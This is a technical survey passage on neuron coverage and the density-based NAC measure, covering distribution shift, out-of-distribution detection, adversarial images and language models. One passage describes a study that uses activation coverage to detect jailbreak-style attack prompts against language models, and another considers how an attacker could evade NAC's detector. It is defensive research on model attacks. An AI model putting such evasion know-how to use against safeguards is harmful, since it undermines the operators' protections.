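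Tian and colleagues kept the gradient term in every run and applied the coverage term to progressively more of the network. Accuracy was 45.4% without the coverage term and 46.7% with it on the first layer only, then rose step by step to 53.1% as they included more layers. This pattern suggests that the coverage term has some effect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of covering more layers. The term sums the outputs of the neurons it includes, so adding layers also makes the regularisation stronger.

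In another test, networks trained on scenes from a video game had to label the parts of real street photographs. Coverage training raised a plain network's score from 29.7 to 34.7. Two networks that already used other techniques for coping with distribution shift gained less, from 33.9 to 35.6 and from 36.6 to 37.2. This suggests that coverage training has much the same effect as those techniques.

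Limiting how many neurons a network can use has produced similar gains on noisy images. The Top-128 vision transformer, which could use only a small share of its neurons for each image patch, improved by two to three points under random noise. The networks and datasets differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but this result makes it hard to attribute the gains on noise specifically to activating more neurons.

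Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, ran a more direct test of direction in an appendix to their paper on NAC, the density-based measure. They added a term to the loss that either spread each neuron's outputs more widely over its range or concentrated them. A ResNet-18 trained on three PACS styles and tested on the fourth had the following average accuracy:

| Training | Average accuracy |
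|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.01% |
| Outputs more spread out | 79.77% |
| Outputs more concentrated | 76.60% |

Spreading neuron outputs helped and concentrating them did harm, a difference that a purely generic account of regularisation wouldn't predict. But the harm was much larger than the benefit. A neuron that gives nearly the same output for every image carries little information, so the harm doesn't show that a normal network needs more spread than it already has.

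The benefit itself is only 0.76 points. Judging by the reported variation over three runs, the standard error of the ordinary network's average is about 0.4 points, so the gain could be chance. Two established methods for coping with distribution shift, CORAL and SelfReg, reached about 80.7% on the same dataset with the same kind of network. (The columns for photographs and sketches appear to be swapped in some rows of the original table, but that doesn't affect the averages.)

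Three of this experiment's authors also worked on the earlier method, and it uses a different loss, so it isn't an independent replication. *Generalization Beyond Feature Alignment* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2024), which the same three also worked on, finds that the common practice of making features similar across image styles tends to reduce their diversity. That fits the idea that varied activations help under distribution shift, but the paper proposes another training method and doesn't repeat the coverage experiment. A useful replication would compare the original coverage term with one that rewards all neurons equally, whether or not an earlier image activated them. If the two worked equally well at the same strength, the benefit would come from stronger activations in general, not from covering unused neurons.

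## Density-based coverage and distribution shift

The most favourable evidence that coverage predicts robustness to distribution shift comes from NAC, a density-based measure that barely resembles ordinary neuron coverage. Liu and colleagues use one version of it to evaluate whole networks and another to score individual inputs.

### How NAC is calculated

The first step gives each neuron a state between 0 and 1 for each input. Let $z$ be the neuron's output, $p$ the probabilities that the network assigns to its $C$ classes, and $u$ a uniform set of probabilities, in which every class gets $1/C$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(u\|p)$ measures how far the network is from complete indecision. The state is

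$$\hat z = \sigma\left(z \cdot \frac{\partial D_{KL}(u\|p)}{\partial z}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha x}}$$

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's output would change the divergence. The user chooses the steepness $\alpha$ of the sigmoid function $\sigma$.

Liu and colleagues show that the gradient is a sum over the classes. Each term multiplies the neuron's effect on a class's score by that class's probability minus $1/C$. Suppose a network with two classes gives an image a probability of 0.9 for car and 0.1 for face. A neuron has an output of 2, and each unit of output adds 1 to the car score and subtracts 1 from the face score. The gradient is $1 \times 0.4 + (-1) \times (-0.4) = 0.8$, its product with the output is 1.6, and the state at $\alpha = 1$ is about 0.83. If both classes had a probability of 0.5, the state would be 0.5. A ReLU neuron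 that is off also has a state of 0.5, because its output is zero. The training data can therefore cover the off state.

The second step builds a histogram for each neuron. Liu and colleagues run some training images through the network (1,000 were enough for their ResNets), divide the range of states into bins, and count the images in each bin. If a bin holds $O$ images and $O^*$ is the number needed to fill it, the bin's score is

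$$\min\left(\frac{O}{O^*},\ 1\right)$$

The cap stops a few very common states from dominating. A neuron with four bins shows how much the choice of $O^*$ matters:

| Images in the bin | 100 | 50 | 10 | 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if 50 images fill a bin | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Score if 100 images fill a bin | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 |

NAC grades a network by averaging these bin scores over all bins and neurons. To score a new input, it looks up the score of the bin that each neuron's state falls into. If this neuron's state falls into the third bin, for example, it contributes 0.2 or 0.1. NAC then averages the scores within each layer and adds up the layer averages. A low total means the input puts many neurons into states that were rare in training.

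An average of 0.55 does not mean that 55% of the neurons activated. For a dead neuron, all 160 images would fall into the same bin, so its average would be 0.25, even though ordinary neuron coverage would count it as uncovered. The dead neuron would also give every new input the maximum score of 1. Repeating every training image would fill the bins further but would not change ordinary coverage.

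Rescaling is the only one of the constructed counterexamples to ordinary coverage that does not affect NAC. When rescaling increases a neuron's output, the gradient shrinks by the same factor, so their product stays the same. Splitting a neuron into five copies gives each copy a fifth of the original product, and adding dead neurons usually lowers the network's average.

### Ranking networks during training

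Liu and colleagues tested the network grade on four datasets from DomainBed, a benchmark for distribution shift. Each dataset contains the same kinds of object in images from four sources. In PACS the sources are four image styles, and in TerraInc they are wildlife cameras at four locations. They trained each network on three sources and measured its accuracy on the fourth. The networks were two ResNets and two vision transformers, all pretrained on ImageNet.

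Training lasted 5,000 steps, and every 300 steps they recorded the network's NAC grade and its out-of-distribution accuracy. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two across these checkpoints (the versions of the network at those steps). They compared NAC with validation accuracy, the accuracy on held-out images from the training sources, which developers commonly use to choose a checkpoint. The table gives averages over the four datasets. The last column shows the accuracy of the checkpoint chosen using images from the fourth source, which a developer would not normally have.

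| Network | Correlation, validation accuracy | Correlation, NAC | Accuracy if validation chooses | Accuracy if NAC chooses | Accuracy if the fourth source chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 61.77% | 62.47% | 64.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 68.34% | 68.51% | 70.65% |
| ViT-t16 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 61.19% | 61.73% | 63.46% |
| ViT-b16 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 73.03% | 74.10% | 76.16% |

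NAC's average correlation was higher for every network, by 0.0128 to 0.1161. It was also higher in 15 of the 16 combinations of network and dataset. The exception was ResNet-50 on VLCS, a dataset made from four collections of photographs. There the correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.29, and the accuracy of the chosen checkpoint fell from 77.70% to 76.41%.

Choosing checkpoints by NAC had a small practical benefit. It raised average accuracy by 0.17 to 1.07 points, which is 7% to 34% of the gain from choosing them with images from the fourth source. Much of the largest improvement in correlation came from one dataset. For ViT-b16 on TerraInc, validation accuracy had a correlation of 0.01 with out-of-distribution accuracy, and NAC had a correlation of 0.20, which is still poor.

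The advantage persisted with the training methods SelfReg and CORAL. On PACS, NAC raised the correlation from 0.62 to 0.67 with SelfReg and from 0.70 to 0.77 with CORAL. The chosen checkpoints gained 0.26 and 0.86 points of accuracy, respectively. Liu and colleagues suspected that too little test data was lowering the correlations, so they tried a dataset of wildlife photographs from 323 sources. The correlation rose as they included more of the test images.

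This is better evidence than any for ordinary neuron coverage, but it has two important limits. The first is that each correlation compares checkpoints from a single training run. Accuracy tends to rise during training, so anything else that rises steadily, even the number of steps completed, would correlate with it. NAC outperformed validation accuracy, which also tends to rise, so it is less likely that NAC only tracks training time. But the experiment doesn't show that NAC can predict which of two separately trained networks would do better on images from a new source.

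The other limit is that Liu and colleagues tuned NAC to agree with the measure it was supposed to improve on. They had no out-of-distribution images to tune on, so they chose the number of bins, the steepness and $O^*$ to maximise NAC's rank correlation with validation accuracy. This avoids using the test data. They also searched different steepness values for each dataset, from 0.01 to 0.1 for TerraInc and from 1 to 5,000 for VLCS. It would be useful to know how well NAC does with the same settings, fixed in advance, for all four datasets.

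*Neural Coherence* (2025) also uses neuron activations to choose checkpoints, but it needs some data from the new distribution. It tracks the activations of several layers during training and checks whether they move in the same direction for the original and new data. NAC needs only the original data, so it is easier to use but has no information about the particular shift a network will face.

### Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

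The version of NAC that scores single inputs has stronger results, but on a different task, which is telling in-distribution images from out-of-distribution ones. Researchers set a cut-off score that 95% of in-distribution images exceed, then report the false positive rate, which is the share of out-of-distribution images that also exceed it and are wrongly accepted. Random guessing would give a rate of 95%. They also report AUROC, the probability that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random out-of-distribution one. Random guessing would give 50%.

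The table shows NAC's false positive rates for two ResNet-18 networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Out-of-distribution images | CIFAR-10 network | CIFAR-100 network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 15.14% | 21.97% |
| House numbers | 14.33% | 24.39% |
| Textures | 17.03% | 40.65% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 26.73% | 73.57% |
| Average | 18.31% | 40.14% |
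| Lowest average among 21 other detectors | 24.27% | 50.74% |

NAC's averages are impressive, but on the CIFAR-100 network it accepted almost three quarters of the Places365 scenes as in-distribution. Its AUROC there was 73.05%, compared with 83.40% for a detector called RMDS. Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the network's low accuracy of 77.25%, which may make its neurons less stable. Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because NAC worked well on the same network when tested with images of digits and house numbers, and on an ImageNet network with an accuracy of about 76%. Part of the reason may be that CIFAR-100 has classes such as forest, mountain and sea, so pictures of scenes could produce familiar activations even after the benchmark's designers removed images with overlapping labels.

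On ImageNet, NAC's main advantage was its consistency across two architectures, and it had the best average over both. With ResNet-50, ASH, a detector that removes some activations and rescales the rest, had a slightly higher average AUROC (95.74% against 95.29%). With ViT-b16, ASH did no better than guessing, while NAC reached 93.16%.

The name "coverage" is also misleading, because some of the method's performance comes from parts of the formula other than the histogram. When Liu and colleagues built histograms of the raw outputs in ResNet-50's last block of layers, the false positive rate on ImageNet was 45.70%. It was 26.89% when they used the full state, which includes the gradient and therefore the network's confidence.

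### Sensitivity to the settings

NAC has no activation threshold, but its own settings can matter just as much. On CIFAR-10, using only the last block of ResNet-18, the steepness of the sigmoid could make the difference between good detection and almost none:

| Steepness $\alpha$ | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 40.07% | 25.64% | 23.50% | 48.99% | 92.69% |

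Saturation of the sigmoid probably explains most of this. Suppose a neuron's product of output and gradient is 0.01 on one image and 0.02 on another, and the histogram has 50 bins of equal width. At $\alpha = 1$, the states are 0.502 and 0.505, which fall into the same bin, so the histogram can't distinguish the two images. At $\alpha = 100$, they are 0.73 and 0.88, several bins apart. At $\alpha = 1{,}000$, both are so close to 1 that they share a bin again.

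The other settings had smaller effects. Raising the number of bins from 50 to 1,000 increased the false positive rate from 23.50% to 40.36%, presumably because the images were spread too thinly across them. Setting the density required for full coverage 50 times too high increased the rate to 36.70%.

A steepness that works on one network may be useless on another. Liu and colleagues used a steepness of 3,000 for the last block of their ImageNet ResNet-50, three times the value that ruined detection on CIFAR-10. For each ResNet detector, they chose twelve settings, three for each of four blocks. Detection also depends on which blocks are used. On CIFAR-100, the last block alone had a false positive rate of 85.84%, and adding the block before it reduced this to 44.92%. The network grade uses only the last block of each ResNet, although a block that is poor at detecting unusual images might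 still be good enough to rank checkpoints.

Liu and colleagues chose the detector's settings using a validation set that included out-of-distribution images, such as 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR networks. This is the benchmark's standard procedure, so it doesn't make the comparison unfair. But people who deploy a network rarely have samples of the shifted inputs it will receive, and settings tuned on one kind of unusual image may not suit another.

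### Detecting a shift and predicting an error

A method that detects out-of-distribution images well may not predict a network's mistakes well. In these detection benchmarks, the out-of-distribution images belong to none of the network's classes, so any class it predicts for them is wrong. In DomainBed, the classes stay the same, so the network can still classify an unfamiliar-looking image correctly.

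Suppose a network trained on photographs correctly classifies 95 of 100 new photographs and 80 of 100 sketches. A detector that flags every sketch and no photograph has a perfect AUROC for detecting the shift. The flag is also informative about errors, since the network misclassifies 20% of the flagged images and 5% of the others. But as a warning of errors, the flag is a false alarm for 80 of the 100 sketches, and it doesn't help find the 20 that are misclassified. The AUROC would be the same if the network classified 99 sketches correctly, or none, so detection performance doesn't measure the network's robustness.

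Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, found that a detector can recognize out-of-distribution images well but fail to recognize the network's errors on in-distribution images. They tested 21 detectors, though not NAC, on 56 ResNet-50 networks. One detector, GRAM, compares statistics of the activations in many layers with those from the training data. It distinguished out-of-distribution images from correctly classified in-distribution ones with an AUROC of 89.67%, and from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 89.66%. Its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers on in-distribution images was 50.03%, about the same as guessing. The network's confidence, measured by its highest class probability, reached 84.75% on that task.

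NAC might predict errors better than GRAM because its states include the network's confidence. The closest evidence comes from networks that predict a number instead of a class. Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026) adapted NAC to this task in *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* by replacing the divergence from a uniform answer with the distance from the network's average prediction. They trained small networks on ten datasets and created shifted inputs by moving the originals about four standard deviations. They compared NAC with two established uncertainty estimates. One is how much ten trained networks disagree, and the other is how much a prediction varies when random neurons are switched off.

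On six of the ten datasets, NAC's scores had the highest correlation with whether an input was shifted. On seven, they had the lowest correlation with the size of the prediction error on ordinary data. Franke and colleagues treat the low correlation with error as a strength because it means NAC responds to the shift without reacting to ordinary errors, but it is a weakness for anyone who wants a warning that an answer is wrong.

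Both findings call for some caution. Franke and colleagues tuned NAC on artificially shifted inputs of the same kind as those in the test, which probably helped it detect them. Some prediction errors come from noise in the correct answers, which no measure of activations could reveal. The study also measured errors only on unshifted data, so unfamiliar activations might still predict errors on shifted data.

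Liu and colleagues reported that NAC gave better-calibrated confidence than two simple baselines, but their test mixed CIFAR-10 images with images from other datasets. A method that gives low confidence to anything unfamiliar does well on this mixture even if it can't identify which CIFAR-10 images the network gets wrong. A more direct test would apply a shift that keeps the labels, such as fog, and check whether the images with the lowest NAC scores are misclassified more often than the rest.

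### Independent tests of detection

The largest independent test of NAC on images gives mixed results. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images from the ImageNet validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. Previous annotators had mistakenly assigned these images to a class, so they are much harder to detect than textures or digits. The researchers ran 21 detectors, including NAC, on eight networks.

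On ResNet-50, NAC had a false positive rate of 96.6% and an AUROC of 55.0%, which is close to guessing. The task was hard for every detector, but the best one on that network did much better, at 80.2% and 74.2%. On SwinV2-B, a type of vision transformer, NAC had the lowest false positive rate, 73.3%, but it beat the next detector by only 0.1 points, or about one image, and 15 of the other 20 detectors had a higher AUROC. The two measures can disagree because the false positive rate depends on a single cut-off, whereas AUROC covers every cut-off.

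NAC did better on IN1k-OOD, a much larger collection (50,000 images). With EVA02-L, the network that generally worked best for detection, NAC had the lowest false positive rate of the 21 detectors (48.2%). It also had the lowest rate (35.7%) on a small sample from which other researchers had removed images containing ImageNet objects. So Rozumnyi and colleagues give no reason to dismiss NAC, but they don't confirm that it generally outperforms other detectors.

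Differences in training may help explain why a detector does well on one network and badly on another. Krumpl and colleagues varied only the training method, keeping the architecture and training images the same. The pairing of detector and training method accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either alone. Several activation-based detectors, including ASH, were at or near their best on the ResNet-50 with standard training. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the detectors' developers had fitted them to the activations that standard training produces.

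Changing the architecture can have an even larger effect. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) report that ASH's average AUROC was 73.4% with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. ASH had reached 95.7% on the same three datasets with ResNet-50.

The kind of shift also matters. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) separates a network's activations into a part that is decisive for its output and a part that has little influence on it. The decisive part was better at detecting out-of-distribution images that resemble the training data, while the other part was better at detecting very different ones. A detector that combines both parts into one score may therefore work better for some shifts than others.

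Krumpl and colleagues also found that robustness to attacks doesn't guarantee good detection of shifts. Most of the networks with below-standard accuracy were adversarially trained, and within this range, detection tended to worsen as accuracy fell. Adversarial training may therefore make it harder to detect that an image comes from a different distribution.

### Adversarial inputs

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether 16 detectors can identify adversarial inputs. They didn't test NAC, but several of the detectors use activations. The table gives the AUROC for separating attacked images from ordinary ones on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's prediction.

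| Detector | Projected gradient descent | Fast gradient sign | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 0.19% | 69.99% | 60.88% |
| SCALE | 0.20% | 66.28% | 57.77% |
| ReAct | 4.15% | 74.14% | 62.88% |
| GRAM | 0.07% | 59.67% | 55.04% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.95% | 52.93% | 49.18% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 95.23% | 73.33% | 65.11% |

An AUROC near zero is much worse than guessing. It means that the detector found nearly every attacked image *more* familiar than the ordinary ones. This probably happens because projected gradient descent keeps pushing after the answer has changed, until the network is very confident in the wrong class and its activations look like those of a typical member of that class. Reversing the detector's score would catch these images, but it would then accept the out-of-distribution images that the detector was designed to reject. (The results for another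 network, Swin-T, are identical to those for a ResNet-18 on a smaller version of ImageNet, so at least one of those columns is probably a mistake.)

The two detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance did far better against projected gradient descent. This distance accounts for how neurons vary together, and Lorenz and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes its resistance to this. NAC scores each neuron separately. Suppose that in training two neurons are always both at 0.2 or both at 0.8, equally often. An attacked image that puts one at 0.2 and the other at 0.8 falls into a full bin for each neuron, so it gets a perfect NAC score, but a Mahalanobis detector would flag it. However, the plain Mahalanobis detector was close to guessing against DeepFool, so modelling the relations between neurons doesn't work against every attack.

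These attacks targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can also alter an image to make its activations look familiar, and Lorenz and colleagues point to earlier studies in which slight changes to out-of-distribution images evaded many detectors. NAC's histogram probably offers little protection, even though it gives an attacker no useful gradient because a small change in a neuron's state usually leaves it in the same bin. An attacker could replace the histogram with a smooth curve, much as Piat and colleagues smoothed their coverage measure to train on it, and follow its gradient. Liu and colleagues didn't try such an attack, so NAC's good detection results apply only to images that nobody has altered to evade it.

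## Coverage in language models

A language model splits text into tokens and computes a separate output for every neuron at every token, so a prompt of 100 tokens gives each neuron 100 outputs. A coverage figure for a language model therefore also depends on how researchers combine those outputs, as well as on which of the model's internal values they count as neurons.

### Units and tokens

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. The hidden neurons of the feed-forward layer resemble those of an ordinary network, but ordinary networks have no obvious counterpart to attention.

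*White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage* (Sekhon, Ji and colleagues, 2022) gave every position in a text its own units. For BERT, a small language model, with texts of up to 128 tokens, this makes about 1.28 million units for the tokens and 2.36 million for the attention weights between pairs of positions. (The paper prints the first number as 0.1 million, but its multiplication gives 1.28 million.) *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) counted the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) counted those outputs and the hidden feed-forward neurons.

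Apart from Sekhon and colleagues, who keep positions separate, researchers need a rule for turning many outputs into one. If $h_{n,j}(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ at token $j$ of a text $x$ with $L$ tokens, the obvious candidates for $out(n,x)$ are the highest output, the average and the last:

$$\max_j h_{n,j}(x), \qquad \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} h_{n,j}(x), \qquad h_{n,L}(x)$$

Ren and colleagues average over the input, while Zhou and colleagues use the last token of the prompt because, in the models they tested, only that token can draw on the whole prompt.

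The choice determines how coverage changes when a prompt gets longer. Suppose a tester puts five tokens of thanks before a five-token question. The thanks activate neuron 3 and don't change any neuron's outputs on the question. At $t = 0.5$, the coverage is as follows.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, highest output | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
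| With thanks, highest output | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Question alone, average output | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
| With thanks, average output | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Coverage rises under one rule, falls under another, and stays the same if only the last token counts.

Under the highest-output rule, a prompt is in effect a test suite of tokens. If each neuron activated on 3% of tokens, roughly the density in T5, a single prompt of 100 tokens would cover about 95% of the neurons. This assumes that tokens are independent, but neighbouring tokens in real text are related, so coverage would grow more slowly. Two suites with the same number of prompts are therefore the same size only if they also have similar numbers of tokens. If the model's own output counts, the length of its answers matters too, because a longer answer has more chances to activate each neuron.

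Coverage depends on length in a different way when each position has its own units. If empty positions don't count, texts of at most 20 tokens can cover no more than 16% of BERT's token units and 2.4% of its attention units, however varied the texts are.

### Why a threshold of zero is arbitrary

According to *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, current models typically use smooth functions in gated layers, where outputs are not strictly zero as they are for an inactive ReLU neuron. A common gated neuron multiplies two different weighted sums of the same inputs, $g$ and $u$, after passing the first through the smooth function SiLU:

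$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g) \cdot u = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}} \cdot u$$

If $g = 2$ and $u = -3$, the output is about −5.3, so the neuron counts as inactive at $t = 0$ despite its large effect on the next layer. If $g = -1$ and $u = -0.1$, the output is about 0.03, so the neuron counts as active although it contributes almost nothing.

The sign of a neuron's output is also arbitrary. Reversing the signs of the weights that produce $u$ and of the neuron's outgoing weights flips the sign of its output but leaves the model's answers unchanged. Unlike rescaling in ReLU networks, this flip changes raw coverage at a threshold of zero. Using the absolute value would remove the dependence on sign, but nearly every neuron would then count as active at that threshold.

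Raising the threshold means deciding which outputs are small enough to ignore, and smooth gated networks seem to tolerate this less well than ReLU networks. *Efficient LLM Inference using Dynamic Input Pruning and Cache-Aware Masking* (2024) compared the language model Mistral-7B with a version converted to ReLU. More than 90% of the ReLU version's activations could be pruned before its performance fell as far as the original's did with much less pruning.

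No single threshold suits every model. Zhou and colleagues set it at 0.1 for OPT-125M, 0.25 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 0.75 for Pythia-12B and 50 for Gemma-2-27B, because the models' outputs differ so much in size. In Llama-2, the neurons' highest outputs also grow from block to block, so neurons in later blocks pass a single model-wide threshold more easily.

### Whether coverage finds failures in text

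Sekhon and colleagues used coverage to shrink test suites. They started with 1,500 automatically generated texts for each of 24 kinds of alteration, such as changed names or typos, and discarded every text that did not raise coverage. Their measure is a form of k-multisection coverage that leaves out words with little influence on the model's answers. On BERT and RoBERTa, this removed 64% of the texts on average and improved failure detection by 13%. Discarding texts at random would leave the failure rate about the same, so this result supports the claim that coverage helps to find failures. But generated texts contain many near-duplicates, which makes filtering unusually easy.

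The study by Ren and colleagues is broader, and its results are less encouraging. They describe it as the first to examine traditional coverage on transformer-based language models, though both Sekhon and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues had already done so. It uses six models, from ALBERT with 12 million parameters (adjustable weights) to LLaMA with 7 billion, so its findings may not carry over to the much larger models now in use. Four of the six tasks are classification: the topic of a news story, the sentiment of a review, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. The other two are translation and summarisation. The seven criteria are ordinary neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, two versions of NLC, and a newer measure of causal links between neurons. Ren and colleagues test ordinary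 coverage at thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and k-multisection coverage with 10, 50 and 100 sections.

In their main experiment, Ren and colleagues took 5,000 test inputs that a model classified correctly and made two test suites by adding 5,000 altered copies for each. The alterations changed the model's answer in one suite, while similar alterations left it unchanged in the other, which provided the control that *DeepGauge* lacked. The table shows how many percentage points each set of copies added to coverage, with harmless copies first and error-causing copies second. Encoder-only models such as BERT read a whole text at once, decoder-only models such as LLaMA predict one token after another, and T5 combines the two designs.

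| Criterion | Decoder-only | Encoder-only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, $t = 0.5$ | 0.4 / 0.9 | 0 / 0 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| Neuron coverage, $t = 0.75$ | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| k-multisection, 100 sections | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Boundary | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |

Almost all of the increase in coverage comes from adding altered text of any kind, and the extra increase from text that causes errors is tiny. The paper gives the average extra increase as 0.28% in one place and 0.32% in another, while its printed values for all criteria average about 0.23 percentage points. The effect may well be real, since many of the differences are statistically significant over five subsamples. For decoder-only models at a threshold of 0.75, the error-causing copies added twice as much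 coverage as the harmless ones. Even there, some of the difference could come from attacks altering the text more heavily than the harmless changes did.

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original 5,000 texts with suites of altered copies of a small subset. They expected coverage to be highest for the originals, lower for a larger set of copies and lowest for a smaller set. This order held in 44 of 55 combinations of model, setting and type of task (the paper prints 56). Ordinary coverage at 0.75 always produced it, whereas at 0.25 BERT scored 100% on all three suites. On photographs, by contrast, ordinary coverage at 0.75 had been higher for noisy copies than for the originals. Swapping a few words probably disturbs a text's average activations less than pixel noise disturbs an image's.

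Another test compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 5,000 texts split between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. For BERT at 0.75, coverage was 59.0% with 2,500 texts from one class, 67.5% with 5,000 from that class, and 83.0% with 5,000 from two classes. This agrees with the evidence from images that coverage rises with the variety of classes in a test suite.

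Finally, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a search for failures. They started with 1,000 texts, made small changes such as replacing a word with a synonym, and made further changes to any text that raised coverage. For translation and summarisation, they measured the damage by the fall in BLEU, a score of how closely the output matches a reference text.

| Guidance | Failures in 10,000 texts | Time | Fall in BLEU | Time |
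|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | – | 7.11% | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s | 7.56% | 2,146 s |
| Boundary | 1,815 | 115 s | 7.94% | 2,990 s |
| Strong activation | 1,801 | 157 s | 7.61% | 3,842 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s | 10.65% | 7,702 s |

Ordinary coverage found 15 more failures than random changes did, a difference that chance could easily produce. The three criteria together found 456 more, an increase of 29%. That search kept a text if any of the three rose, so it had more texts to build on, which may explain part of the gain. The paper doesn't report how long the random search took. If random changes are much faster, a tester could try more of them in the same time and might find just as many failures.

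All these experiments concern the quality of test suites. Ren and colleagues did not compare the coverage of different models with their accuracy under attack, so they did not test whether coverage predicts robustness.

### Separating kinds of prompt

Zhou and colleagues asked whether coverage distinguishes ordinary prompts from harmful ones. They started with 1,500 ordinary questions and either added 500 prompts of another kind or replaced 500 of the questions with them. Attack prompts are designed to make a model answer harmful requests it should refuse. The table gives the relative change in neuron coverage, averaged over four models.

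| 500 prompts | Attention, added | Attention, swapped | Feed-forward, added | Feed-forward, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of ordinary questions | +3.2% | −4.0% | +0.9% | −3.6% |
| Plain harmful requests | +6.2% | −0.1% | +2.4% | −1.2% |
| Attack prompts | +15.2% | +10.7% | +3.0% | −0.5% |

The swapped columns are more informative because the suites have the same number of prompts. Attack prompts had clearly higher coverage than ordinary questions in the attention layers but slightly lower coverage in the feed-forward layers, so the direction of the difference depends on which values count as neurons. The difference also shrank in the three larger models as they generated more tokens.

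A small classifier given only the number of active attention units in each block distinguished attack prompts from ordinary ones with an average accuracy of 93.61% over three models. The average gives equal weight to six sets of prompts, four of them attacks. The classifier for Pythia-12B wrongly flagged 18% of the ordinary questions from a dataset it had not seen in training, which would be a serious problem in a service where most prompts are harmless.

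The increase in coverage when attack prompts were added more likely reflects the prompts' unusual wording and content than a failure of the models' safeguards. Two of the four models, OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, had no safety training, and Pythia had the largest increase (24%). The experiment shows that activation counts can separate kinds of input, but it does not show which inputs a model will handle badly or which models are harder to attack.

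### Predicting wrong answers

The closest evidence on whether unfamiliar activations signal errors comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* They had a model answer each question 64 times and recorded which feed-forward neurons contributed more than a threshold amount to at least one token of each answer. On competition mathematics, wrong answers activated more distinct neurons than correct ones. The difference remained when answers were compared after the same number of tokens, so answer length does not explain it.

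Chen and colleagues then used the active neurons to choose one of the 64 answers. One method chose the answer with the fewest active neurons, and the other chose the answer whose active neurons were most similar to those of its closest neighbours among the other answers. The results below are for Qwen3-4B-Think. The last three columns are programming tests, where answers vary too much for a majority vote.

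| Choice | Mathematics | Science | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all answers | 74.6% | 66.3% | 96.0% | 61.9% | 84.6% |
| Fewest neurons | 85.0% | 66.7% | 92.7% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| Most similar neurons | 85.0% | 68.7% | 98.2% | 61.7% | 86.0% |
| Majority vote | 86.7% | 68.2% | – | – | – |

Choosing the answer that activated the fewest neurons greatly improved results in mathematics but worsened them on all three programming tests. Choosing the answer whose active neurons were most similar to those of the other answers worked better, but with a second model it also did worse than average on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. Answers reached by similar reasoning probably activate similar neurons, so this method may work much like a majority vote. This is only a partial test of the claim, because "unfamiliar" here means unlike the model's other answers to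 the same question, not unlike its training data. The number of active neurons was also correlated with the model's uncertainty about its next token, and in some settings it may add little information beyond that uncertainty.

### Coverage over learned features

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so one alternative to counting neurons is to count the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a layer's activations. An automatic method labels each feature, and coverage is the share of features that a set of prompts activates.

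Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, applied this idea to the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. They averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of each text, so that long texts would not dominate, and compared its total across texts with that of the average feature. Ten benchmarks together missed 314 features of Llama-3.1-8B, about 1%. One of these was labeled "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". Testers can use such a label to write new questions, which would be hard to do from only the index of a neuron that never activated.

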